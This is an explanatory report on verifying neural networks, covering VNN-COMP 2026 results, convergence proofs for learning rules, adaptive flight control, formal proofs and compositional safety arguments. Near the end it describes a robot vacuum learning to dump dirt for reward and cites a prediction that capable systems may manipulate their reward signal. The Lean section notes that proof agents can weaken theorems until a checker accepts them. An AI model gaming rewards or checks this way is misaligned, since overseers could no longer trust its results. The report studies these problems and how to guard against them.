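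*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same points for the previous edition. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks in that edition to 24 in 2026, which makes it hard to measure progress from one year to the next. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to measure that progress.

### Ranking and share of instances solved

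α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6, NeuralSAT with 1,725.5 and NNV with 1,149.5. Vibecheck was a newcomer. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and it received no penalties for wrong answers. The leading tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics cards.

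α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But many instances were easy. Nearly a third belong to one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without branch and bound, solved 46 per cent of the total. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

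| Networks | Benchmark | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | ACAS Xu | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | safeNLP | 1,080 | 100% | 96.9% |
| Controller with 275 parameters | LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 100% | 10.0% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | CORA | 180 | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Convolutional image classifiers, 100 classes | CIFAR-100 | 200 | 80.0% | 59.5% |
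| Convolutional image classifier, 200 classes | TinyImageNet | 200 | 88.5% | 55.0% |
| Convolutional image classifier, 138 million parameters | VGGNet-16 | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | Traffic Signs | 45 | 80.0% | 2.2% |
| Small vision transformers | ViT | 200 | 61.5% | 35.0% |

(A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole picture. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate parts of its input to one another.)

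As in Sherlock's tests, network size is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, some of which let only one pixel change and others all 150,528 input values. The controller in LSNC-ReLU is about half a million times smaller than VGGNet-16, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 LSNC-ReLU instances, and the next best tool solved nine.

A property also counts as "solved" if a tool shows that it is false. On the traffic sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. Counterexamples are useful to engineers who can still change the network, but they cannot support a safety argument.

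The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads each, and they classify only about 60 per cent of their test pictures correctly. Their proposers simplified them because full-sized ones would have been too hard to verify. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but the proofs cover only the small classifier that receives 30 of them. The safeNLP results therefore don't show that tools can verify language models.

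### ACAS Xu: 45 collision-avoidance networks

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

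The benchmark uses ten properties from the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verification tool. The first property, the simplest kind of range guarantee, is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The third is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. To prove this, a tool must bound the difference between two scores.

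Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, which makes 186 instances. Each instance has a time limit of 116 seconds, so that the whole set fits into six hours. When the properties were new, checking one took from several seconds to several days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances, and PyRAT took less than two seconds on many of them.

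The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Even the proved properties do not guarantee correct advice. The third property, for example, rules out one particularly bad piece of advice but would still allow the network to recommend a left turn when a right turn was needed. An accuracy guarantee would need to specify the correct advisory for every position of the two aircraft. The tools' developers have also had years to improve their programs on these same networks, so proving or disproving every property here does not mean that a new controller of the same size will be easy to verify.

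### Certified accuracy of image networks

Konstantin Kaulen proposed one of the 2026 benchmarks, for which he used certified training to train six convolutional networks on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

For each picture, the tool tries to prove that the network still classifies it correctly when every pixel value changes by up to a set amount. With a limit of 2/255, a brightness value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by up to 2. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unchanged pictures that the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which the tool also proves that the classification stays correct under every change within the limit.

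| Pictures and limit | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

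Even the best of these networks has no guarantee for a third of its test pictures, although the permitted change is barely visible. When the limit rises from 2/255 to 8/255, certified accuracy falls to about 35 per cent, and this broader guarantee also comes with more mistakes on unchanged pictures.

Computing time is also an obstacle, though a smaller one. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each, a total of about 35 days of computing without an answer. The unfinished checks also make it unclear which of the first two networks is more robust. The wide one has the lower certified accuracy, but if every unfinished check had ended in a proof, it would have reached 74.61 per cent and the narrower one only 72.62 per cent.

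Unfinished checks cannot explain the whole gap between standard and certified accuracy. For the first network, the gap is 17.5 percentage points, and unfinished checks account for at most 6.58 of them. At least 10.9 per cent of the pictures therefore have a counterexample within the limit, so a faster tool could not certify them.

The competition itself used only 60 of these checks, and Kaulen deliberately included many hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16.

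A small change to every pixel is also an unrealistic model of how a real camera's images change. MetaRoom, another benchmark, starts from camera movements in a room. Its properties let each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values it takes during a movement, which covers every picture the moving camera could take and many it could not take. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 instances, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera moves much further than that between pictures.

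### Properties that bound an error

Most image properties require a label to stay the same. A few other benchmarks require the network's output to stay close to the value given by a formula, such as a motor voltage f(x) that must stay close to 5x.

The clearest example is LinearizeNN, which concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its properties have the form

Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U

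where Ax + b is a simple linear model of the controller and L and U set the permitted deviation. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, and 59 of the properties held. A proof of this kind lets engineers use the linear model, with a known margin of error, in place of the network when they analyse the aircraft's movement. It does not show that the controller steers well. The network in the benchmark also includes a second network that generates the camera pictures from the aircraft's position, so the proof covers generated pictures, not those from a real camera.

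NN4Sys includes networks that predict where a database stores a record. The correct position is known, so the properties can bound the prediction error directly. The benchmark also covers other computing tasks, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of its instances. In ml4acopf, a network predicts settings for a power grid. Extra layers calculate how far these settings violate physical and operating limits, and the properties bound the worst violation. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 instances and found counterexamples to six. However, settings within every limit may still be needlessly expensive, so these proofs too cover only part of what "accurate" would mean for a grid operator.

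### Testing the tools themselves

Verification tools can have bugs, and the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another produces a valid counterexample, the proof is wrong. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed and earn 10 points.

SAT ReLU avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. Edoardo Manino, who proposed it, generated 100 logical formulas, of which exactly half can be made true by some choice of true and false for their variables. He turned each into a network that has a counterexample only if its formula can be made true. Each input stands for a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A clause such as "a or b or not c" can become the neuron

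ReLU(c − a − b)

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network must also reject inputs between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in logic. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) can do this, because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA received one.

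SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains some counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT seven and CORA none. PyRAT and CORA received no penalties, so they were right not to claim a proof where they had found no counterexample. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty in the main track.

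Across all the main-track benchmarks, the penalties were very uneven:

| Tool | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v | 0 |

These numbers combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, but counterexample errors are much less dangerous than false proofs in a safety argument. Agate's developer, for example, attributes its penalties to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The penalties still affected the ranking. NeuralSAT correctly solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, but 86 penalties reduced its score for that benchmark to zero. Without its penalties, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

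A bigger weakness is that the competition gives points for correct answers even when no proof supports them. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Such answers earned full points 204 times, including 115 times on ACAS Xu.

The same weakness makes ACT's result on the transformer benchmark hard to interpret. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly every instance with a counterexample that an ordinary search could find, so the benchmark may fail to expose an unsound tool, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge. ACT may have made a real advance, but its score is not enough to establish that. In the long term, the organisers aim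 to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Numerical tolerance

Computers round numbers, so a tool and the organisers' reference program can calculate slightly different outputs for the same input. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, which meant that a true property could be judged false. For example, the two-input network from the previous section never outputs more than 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, but an input of (1.0001, 0), just outside that range, gives 2.0002. With a tolerance on the inputs, one tool could have proved the limit of 2 while another submitted this input as a counterexample, and both results would have been correct under the rules.

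In 2026, the input of a counterexample had to lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of the reference program. If the output violated the property, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had claimed a proof received a penalty. If the output only came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received its 10 points, but other tools were not penalised.

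The tolerance rule treats borderline cases consistently but does not determine which answer is right. In a separate benchmark of 50 instances on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance must have earned credit for both a proof and a counterexample, probably because of the tolerance rule. Giving the tool a requirement with a fixed margin, such as a limit of 5.9 V for a motor that can accept 6 V, would avoid most such disputes.

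### Who chooses the problems, and how much they cover

The teams that enter tools also vote on the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the teams vote for it. Many teams also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24, including SoundnessBench and the transformers. For its CIFAR-100 benchmark, it left out pictures that basic linear bounds could already verify, so the results look worse than they would on randomly chosen pictures. SuperSimple, which depends on such bounds, proved none of that benchmark's properties.

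Teams can also prepare for the benchmarks. The timetable in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) put the vote on benchmarks a month before the deadline for final tool scripts. On the VNN-COMP website, the organisers ask proposers to generate instances from a random seed. This makes it harder to prepare for individual instances, but a team can still choose settings that suit each kind of network. An engineer with a new network would have to find good settings alone, so the competition probably shows how the tools perform when experts configure them.

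The most important limit is how much of the input space a property covers. A typical image property covers small changes to one picture, so 200 proofs cover only small changes to 200 pictures, not the inputs between them. Properties that cover everything a component could receive are rarer, and the networks involved have few inputs. In TLL Verify Bench, tools must determine whether a network's single output stays above or below a given number for all inputs in a square. The networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 instances.

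The cersyve benchmark comes closest to what a controller's safety argument needs. Its networks have two to six inputs and combine a controller, a model of the controlled system, and a safety certificate. The certificate is a function meant to identify states from which the system will remain safe. The properties must hold for every state within stated bounds. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances, proving six and disproving six. Each proof assumes that the model matches the real system.

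## Proofs about learning algorithms: convergence, stability and bounded weights

The proofs and competition results so far concern networks with fixed weights. Some components keep learning while they operate, such as a flight controller that adapts to a damaged wing. A single update can invalidate a range proof made for the old weights, and rerunning a verification tool after every update is rarely practical when updates occur many times a second. Engineers can instead prove a property of the learning rule, and the proof then covers all the weights the rule can produce.

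These proofs often conclude that the algorithm "converges", which can mean any of four things:

- **The weights settle.** Each weight approaches a fixed value.
- **The loss settles.** The training error, or whatever quantity the rule is reducing, approaches a fixed value.
- **The tracking error vanishes.** The controlled machine ends up following the desired motion.
- **The result is optimal.** No other weights would do better by the stated measure.

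All four describe the long run, so none of them limits what the component does along the way.

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers a loss J(w) by repeatedly moving the weights against its slope:

w ← w − α · ∇J(w)

Here the gradient ∇J(w) lists the slope of the loss for each weight, and α is the step size. The standard theorem requires the loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global minimum. The loss must also be smooth, meaning that its gradient has a Lipschitz constant L. If the loss has a minimum and α is between 0 and 2/L, the weights converge to a minimum and the loss converges to its lowest possible value.

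For the loss J(w) = (w − 3)², L is 2, so α must be below 1. Each step multiplies w − 3 by 1 − 2α. With α = 0.25, the distance between w and 3 halves at each step, and with α = 1.1 it grows by 20 per cent. With α = 1, a weight that starts at 0 jumps between 0 and 6 forever, while the loss stays at 9. An engineer who plotted only the loss would see a flat line and might conclude that training had finished.

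The loss can also converge while the weights grow without bound. The function ln(1 + e^(−w)), a common loss for classifiers, approaches zero as w increases but never reaches it, so gradient descent drives the loss towards zero and w towards infinity. If the component's output is w·x, no fixed output range will hold indefinitely as training continues.

Most neural networks have non-convex losses. If such a loss is smooth and cannot fall below zero, the same limit on α guarantees only that the loss never rises and that its slope approaches zero, which can happen at a poor local minimum. ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition, because their slope can jump where a neuron switches on or off.

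### Q-learning with a table

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, keeps a table with an entry q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total future reward after taking that action, with each reward counting γ times as much for every step of delay, where γ is below 1. After the program takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates one entry:

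q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max q(s′, b) − q(s, a))

The maximum is over all actions b available in s′.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives exact conditions under which the whole table approaches the optimal values with probability 1. There must be finitely many states and actions. The program must choose its actions by a fixed policy that can get from any state-action pair to any other, without visiting them in a rigid cycle. This ensures that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step size at time t must be 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

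The usual Robbins–Monro condition on step sizes is broader. It requires the steps to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum. The infinite sum allows the entries to reach the right answer from any starting values, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of random noise die out. Values of ν above 1/2 and up to 1 meet both requirements. Zhang explains that the narrower range comes from the proof technique, and proves the result for all Robbins–Monro step sizes when the samples are independent.

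A range guarantee for the table needs much weaker assumptions. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and all entries start between 0 and 10. With any step size up to 1, each new entry is a weighted average of the old entry, which is at most 10, and r + γ · max q(s′, b), which is at most 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Neither can be negative, so every entry stays between 0 and 10, even if the program never tries some actions. But the entry for an untried action keeps its starting value, even if that value is wrong.

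### An adaptive controller, worked through

Adaptive control applies learning to a machine whose behaviour the designer only partly knows. Let x be an aircraft's pitch rate, the speed at which its nose rises or falls, and write x′ for the rate of change of x. A very simple model is

x′ = ax + u

where u is the controller's command and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the aircraft is unstable, and a small movement grows unless the controller counteracts it. The designer wants the aircraft to behave like a reference model that follows the pilot's command r smoothly:

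xₘ′ = −xₘ + r

The controller uses u = −θx + r, with one adjustable weight θ. Substituting this gives x′ = (a − θ)x + r, which matches the reference model exactly if θ = a + 1. The designer cannot set θ to that value because a is unknown, so the controller has to learn it. Let e = x − xₘ be the tracking error and q = θ − (a + 1) the weight error. The learning rule is

θ′ = γex

Here γ is the learning speed, unrelated to the γ in Q-learning. The rule uses only quantities that the controller can measure or calculate.

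The proof has four steps.

1. Subtracting the reference model from the aircraft's equation gives e′ = −e − qx.
2. Since a + 1 is constant, q changes at the same rate as θ, so q′ = γex.
3. Define V = e²/2 + q²/(2γ), a single number that combines both errors. Its rate of change is ee′ + qq′/γ = e(−e − qx) + qex.
4. The terms −eqx and +qex cancel, leaving V′ = −e².

V can therefore never increase. A function used in this way is called a Lyapunov function. The proof does not require the value of a, because the learning rule makes the unknown quantities cancel.

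If γ = 1 and the errors start at e = 0 and q = 2, then V starts at 2. So e² + q² never exceeds 4, and both errors always stay between −2 and 2.

The tracking error also converges to zero if the pilot's command is bounded. V falls at the rate e² and cannot drop below zero, so the integral of e² over all time is at most 2. All the quantities in the equation for e′ are bounded, so e cannot change arbitrarily fast. If e kept returning to 0.5, for example, each return would add at least a fixed amount to the integral, and the integral would eventually exceed 2.

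However, θ may not reach its ideal value. Suppose that x and xₘ both start at 0.5 and the pilot commands zero. Both pitch rates decay to zero, and learning stops because θ′ contains the factor x. The weight error ends at about 1.98, close to its starting value. A steady non-zero command would have reduced the error to zero in this example. With many weights, the commands usually have to vary enough to reveal the effect of each one, a condition called persistent excitation.

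Tracking can be perfect even when a weight is wrong. If q = −2 and everything else is zero, the tracking error is zero and nothing changes. But the aircraft's equation is now x′ = x, which is unstable. If a gust pushes x to 0.1 while learning is on, x rises to about 1 before learning corrects the weight and x returns to zero. If someone had frozen the weight because the tracking looked perfect, x would have kept growing.

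### From bounded weights to a bounded output

The bounds on e and q also limit the command u. Suppose the designer knows that a lies between −1 and 1, so the ideal θ lies between 0 and 2, and starts θ at 2 with no tracking error. The weight error can never become larger than it was at the start, so θ stays between −2 and 2. If r and xₘ stay between −1 and 1, x cannot exceed 3 in size, and

|u| ≤ |θ| · |x| + |r| ≤ 2 × 3 + 1 = 7

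This range guarantee holds for every weight that learning can produce from that start. The bound on e guarantees the accuracy of the pitch rate. Both guarantees rely on the equation x′ = ax + u.

A small error in that equation can make the weight unbounded. If x′ includes a constant disturbance of 0.1 and the pilot commands zero, the tracking error still approaches zero, but θ rises slowly without limit because θ′ = γx² never quite reaches zero. A very large θ makes a real controller overreact to sensor noise and delays.

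A *projection* prevents this drift by discarding any update that would push a weight past a set limit. With limits of 0 and 2, a discarded update could only have moved θ further from its ideal value, so the proof that V never increases still works when there is no disturbance. The limits on θ hold even with a disturbance, because the program enforces them. If the sensor cannot report a pitch rate with magnitude above 3, u stays between −7 and 7 whatever the aircraft does. The program cannot enforce the accuracy guarantee in the same way, because that guarantee depends on the aircraft matching the equation used to model it.

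The same calculation works for larger networks. If learning changes only the output weights and each hidden neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, ten output weights limited to ±0.5 keep the output within ±5. If learning changes the weights in every layer, engineers can give each weight an interval and apply the interval methods used for fixed networks.

### NASA's F-15 flights

NASA used this kind of analysis on a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. The controller computed commands from an approximate model of the aircraft, and neural networks learned to correct for the model's errors during flight. A Lyapunov proof for the design showed that the tracking error and the network weights stayed bounded.

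*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 the project let the network learn in real time while the flight control system injected aerodynamic failures. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes one test that abruptly made the aircraft less stable, as a real failure might. Pilots flew this test with and without adaptation. Another test simulated a stabilator (a movable tail surface) frozen in place.

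A boundedness proof like the one above does not rule out pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. The proof treats the command r as an outside signal, but a pilot changes r in response to x. Even an oscillation that stays within the proved bounds can make the aircraft hard to fly.

Proving that weights stay bounded also does not show that they reach correct values. Researchers separately proved that a network in an adaptive flight control system settles as it learns, whatever its starting point, but only when the data come from a fixed source. An aircraft in flight produces changing data, so they proposed monitoring stability in real time. NASA's engineers also built limiters to reduce the effect of wrong network commands, so flight safety did not depend on the proof alone.

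### Proofs that a computer has checked

Long convergence proofs can contain mistakes. Zhang lists several in reinforcement learning. One major result in a peer-reviewed paper on an "actor-critic" method was entirely wrong, according to the paper's erratum, and the first edition of a textbook had a major gap that the second edition repaired. Proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle and Lean reduce this risk by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language.

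In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) used Coq to prove that value iteration and policy iteration converge to an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and all the transition probabilities and rewards are known. They did this because safety methods in formally constrained reinforcement learning had relied on learning algorithms that nobody had verified. Their proof uses contraction: each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error in the value estimates by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 an initial error of 10 falls below 0.01 within 66 sweeps. Unlike most convergence theorems, this gives a useful bound after a finite number of sweeps. As a test case, they modelled a turtle on a five-by-five grid that, a quarter of the time, moves in the opposite direction to the one chosen.

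Q-learning is harder to analyse because the program learns from random experience. Other researchers had proved a relevant theorem of Dvoretzky's in Coq and Isabelle, but had not completed a proof for Q-learning. Zhang completed one in Lean in 2025, and also covered linear temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy with a weighted sum of features instead of a table. One formula that a human reader would accept immediately took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project. The proof does not cover programs that change their policy as they learn, as most practical ones do. Zhang expects that extending it to them would need major changes.

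Zhang judged in November 2025 that language models could not do such work alone. By September 2026, *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) reported a system of AI agents that turns a published algorithm, theorem and proof into Lean without human help. The system completed 33 developments, mostly from one textbook on optimisation, with no unproved steps in the algorithms' own code. The work exposed 28 wrong formulas, gaps or mismatches between algorithm and analysis across 22 of the developments.

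One of these errors resembles using a range guarantee outside its input set. The textbook assumes that a function is smooth on a set X, but a proof evaluates a related function at a point one gradient step away, which may lie outside X. For example, if X is the interval from 0 to 1, a step of 0.3 down from 0.1 lands at −0.2, where the assumption does not apply. The agents' repair needed an extra assumption.

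Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. An agent that gets stuck can add an assumption or weaken the conclusion until Lean accepts the proof. Wang and colleagues therefore use a separate AI reviewer to compare each revision with the source. In a test on 43 difficult cases, removing this reviewer raised the number of incorrect repairs from one to six. They acknowledge that repeated errors by the reviewing models could still shift a theorem away from its source, so anyone who relies on such a proof should read the formal statement. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), which covers smooth convex losses, includes Lean proofs and an audit of whether the formal theorems match the printed ones.

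Checking a finished proof takes little time. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports that Lean's core checker took 155 seconds to accept a 7,384-line Lean project on an accelerated form of gradient descent. But proofs like these concern algorithms that calculate with exact real numbers. The program in a robot rounds its numbers, so showing that it implements the algorithm is a further task.

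### Bounding every weight that training could reach

A convergence theorem describes where the weights end up in general, but one can also calculate limits on the weights directly for a particular training run. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this for cases in which some of the training data may be wrong. It allows up to n training examples to change, disappear or be replaced, and computes a set that contains every weight vector that training could then produce. If a property, such as a motor voltage staying between 0 and 6 V, holds for every weight vector in that set, it holds for the trained network whichever of the permitted changes occurred.

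At each training step, the method bounds the gradient over every permitted change to the data and every weight vector still possible, then applies the update to the whole set of possible weight vectors. The simplest version keeps one interval per weight. An earlier paper, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), extends CROWN's linear bounds to networks whose weights are intervals, which gives tighter bounds on the gradient.

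Interval bounds can still become useless quickly. Take a single weight w that learns the average of two measurements, 1 and 3, one of which may be wrong by up to 0.2. The correct average is then somewhere between 1.9 and 2.1. With a step size of 0.5, the update is

w ← w − 0.5 · (w − average)

If training starts from w = 0, the weights it can reach after ten steps span an interval about 0.2 wide. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two w's in the formula as independent, so its interval widens by more than half at every step and is 11.3 wide after ten. That interval is sound, but it is so much wider than the true one that it is almost useless. Linear bounds avoid some of this excess width, as they do in fixed networks.

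*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by writing the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether an attacker changed it. Solving the problem finds the most damaging permitted attack and proves that none is worse. The experiments achieve exact results only for small linear models.

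Both methods assume fixed starting weights and a fixed order of training examples, so a new random seed requires a new proof. They also start from a known dataset, but a robot that learns in use receives data that isn't known in advance. Treating all of that data as replaceable would usually make the bounds too wide to be useful. A projection is cruder, but it limits the weights for any data.

### Baird's example

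The Q-learning theorem requires a separate table entry for every state and action, which is impossible when the state is a camera image. Practical systems therefore use a function with shared weights, and then learning can diverge even in very simple problems. Leemon Baird published the standard example in 1995. The version in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook has seven states, eight weights and no rewards, so the correct value of every state is zero, which the weights can represent exactly. Learning is *off-policy*, meaning that the program evaluates one policy using experience from another. The policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state, while the policy that gathers the data visits all seven equally often, and the weights grow without limit.

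A smaller example with two states and one weight shows why. The program estimates the value of the first state as w and that of the second as 2w. The policy under evaluation moves from the first state to the second and stays there, with no reward, so w should be zero. Take γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The TD update then has these effects:

- An update in the first state moves its estimate, w, towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. This multiplies w by 1.08.
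- An update in the second state moves its estimate, 2w, towards 1.8w. This multiplies w by 0.96.

If the program followed the policy under evaluation, it would spend nearly all its time in the second state, and w would shrink to zero. If the data instead come equally from both states, each pair of updates multiplies w by about 1.037, and a weight that starts at 1 reaches about 37 after 100 pairs. The program visits both states infinitely often, and step sizes that meet the Robbins–Monro condition only slow the growth, so the conditions that guarantee convergence for a table do not guarantee it here.

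Zhang's proof for linear TD avoids the problem because its data come from the policy being evaluated. A projection that limits w to 10 would also stop the growth, but w would stay close to 10. The range guarantee would be valid, but the program would have a large permanent error, because it would estimate values of about 10 and 20 for two states whose true value is zero.

### Harm before convergence and after it

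A component can do damage before its learning converges. The Q-learning theorem assumes that the robot keeps trying every action in every state, including driving towards the stairs. If the robot cannot recover from a fall, it can no longer reach the other states, and the theorem does not apply. In Zhang's version, the policy that gathers the data never changes, so the robot does not become safer during training even as its table improves.

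The adaptive controller does have a bound that holds from the start, but a tracking error of 2 may already be too large. Faster learning tightens it. When the tracking error starts at zero, the Lyapunov argument gives

|e| ≤ |q(0)| / √γ

so with an initial weight error of 2, raising γ from 1 to 100 cuts the limit from 2 to 0.2. However, a controller that learns this fast also reacts strongly to noise and delays, which the simple equation leaves out.

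Learning can also converge exactly as proved and still produce unwanted behaviour. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner in Russell and colleagues' example earns 1 for picking up a load of dirt and 0 for emptying it back onto the floor. With γ = 0.9, cleaning up once and stopping is worth 1, while dumping and cleaning forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3. Q-learning will therefore learn to dump the dirt, and further training will only make its estimate of that policy's value more accurate. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* predicts that very capable systems may similarly try to manipulate or take control of the reward signal. A proof of convergence to the highest total reward would not prevent this, because manipulating the signal may be the policy that earns the most.

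## Combining component guarantees into a system proof

A bound on a network's output helps a safety argument only if it matches what the neighbouring components need. Suppose the supplier of the robot's slope sensor proves that the sensor's output stays between 0 and 1.2 V, and a verification tool proves that the network keeps the motor voltage between 0 and 6 V for every input between 0 and 1 V. Both proofs are correct, but together they don't guarantee that the motor voltage stays in that range, because neither covers the network's behaviour for inputs above 1 V.

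### The assume-guarantee rule

The rule for joining such proofs uses statements with three parts. In the notation of Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system in which A holds, P holds too. For a system made of M₁ and M₂, the rule is:

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩

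Here "true" means there is no assumption, and ‖ means the components run together. In the robot, M₁ is the network, M₂ is the sensor, A is "the sensor voltage is between 0 and 1 V" and P is "the motor voltage is between 0 and 6 V".

In a longer chain, each component's guarantee must imply the next one's assumption. The guarantee can be stronger than necessary, so a sensor that delivers between 0.1 and 0.9 V also fits. If the sensor can deliver up to 1.2 V, an engineer can fix the mismatch by proving the network's contract for inputs up to 1.2 V or by limiting the sensor's output to 1 V.

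Feedback makes the rule harder to apply because two contracts can each assume what the other guarantees. For example, a camera network may estimate a vehicle's position accurately only while the vehicle is in its lane, but the vehicle may need accurate estimates to stay there.

Joining two such contracts without further conditions is unsound. Suppose two components each output the number they receive. Both satisfy the contract "if the input is at most 1, the output is at most 1". If each one's output is the other's input, both connections could carry the value 100 without either component violating its contract. If one of them instead outputs the number it received one step earlier, starting with 0, both outputs stay at 0 because every later value is a copy of an earlier one.

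The delay makes a proof by induction possible. The proof establishes the guarantees at the first step, then shows that if they hold up to any step, they also hold at the next. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu explain in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) that sound circular rules use induction over time, over the formulas to be checked, or over both.

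### A lane-keeping example

Let p be a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, positive to the right. A network estimates this distance from a camera picture, and the controller steers back by half the estimate p̂. Wind and bumps add a disturbance w:

next p = p − 0.5·p̂ + w, with |w| ≤ 0.3

The vehicle must stay within 2 m of the centre. Suppose that whenever it does, the network's estimate is within ε of the truth. Writing p̂ = p + e, where e is the error, gives

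next p = 0.5p − 0.5e + w

|next p| ≤ 0.5 × 2 + 0.5ε + 0.3 = 1.3 + 0.5ε

The result is at most 2 exactly when ε is at most 1.4 m. The positions within 2 m of the centre then form an *invariant set*, which the vehicle never leaves once it is inside. The argument is circular but sound, because each estimate affects only the next position. With any larger error, the vehicle could leave the set. For example, with an error of 1.5 m, a vehicle at 2 m could get an estimate of 0.5 m and a push of 0.3 m, and end up at 2.05 m.

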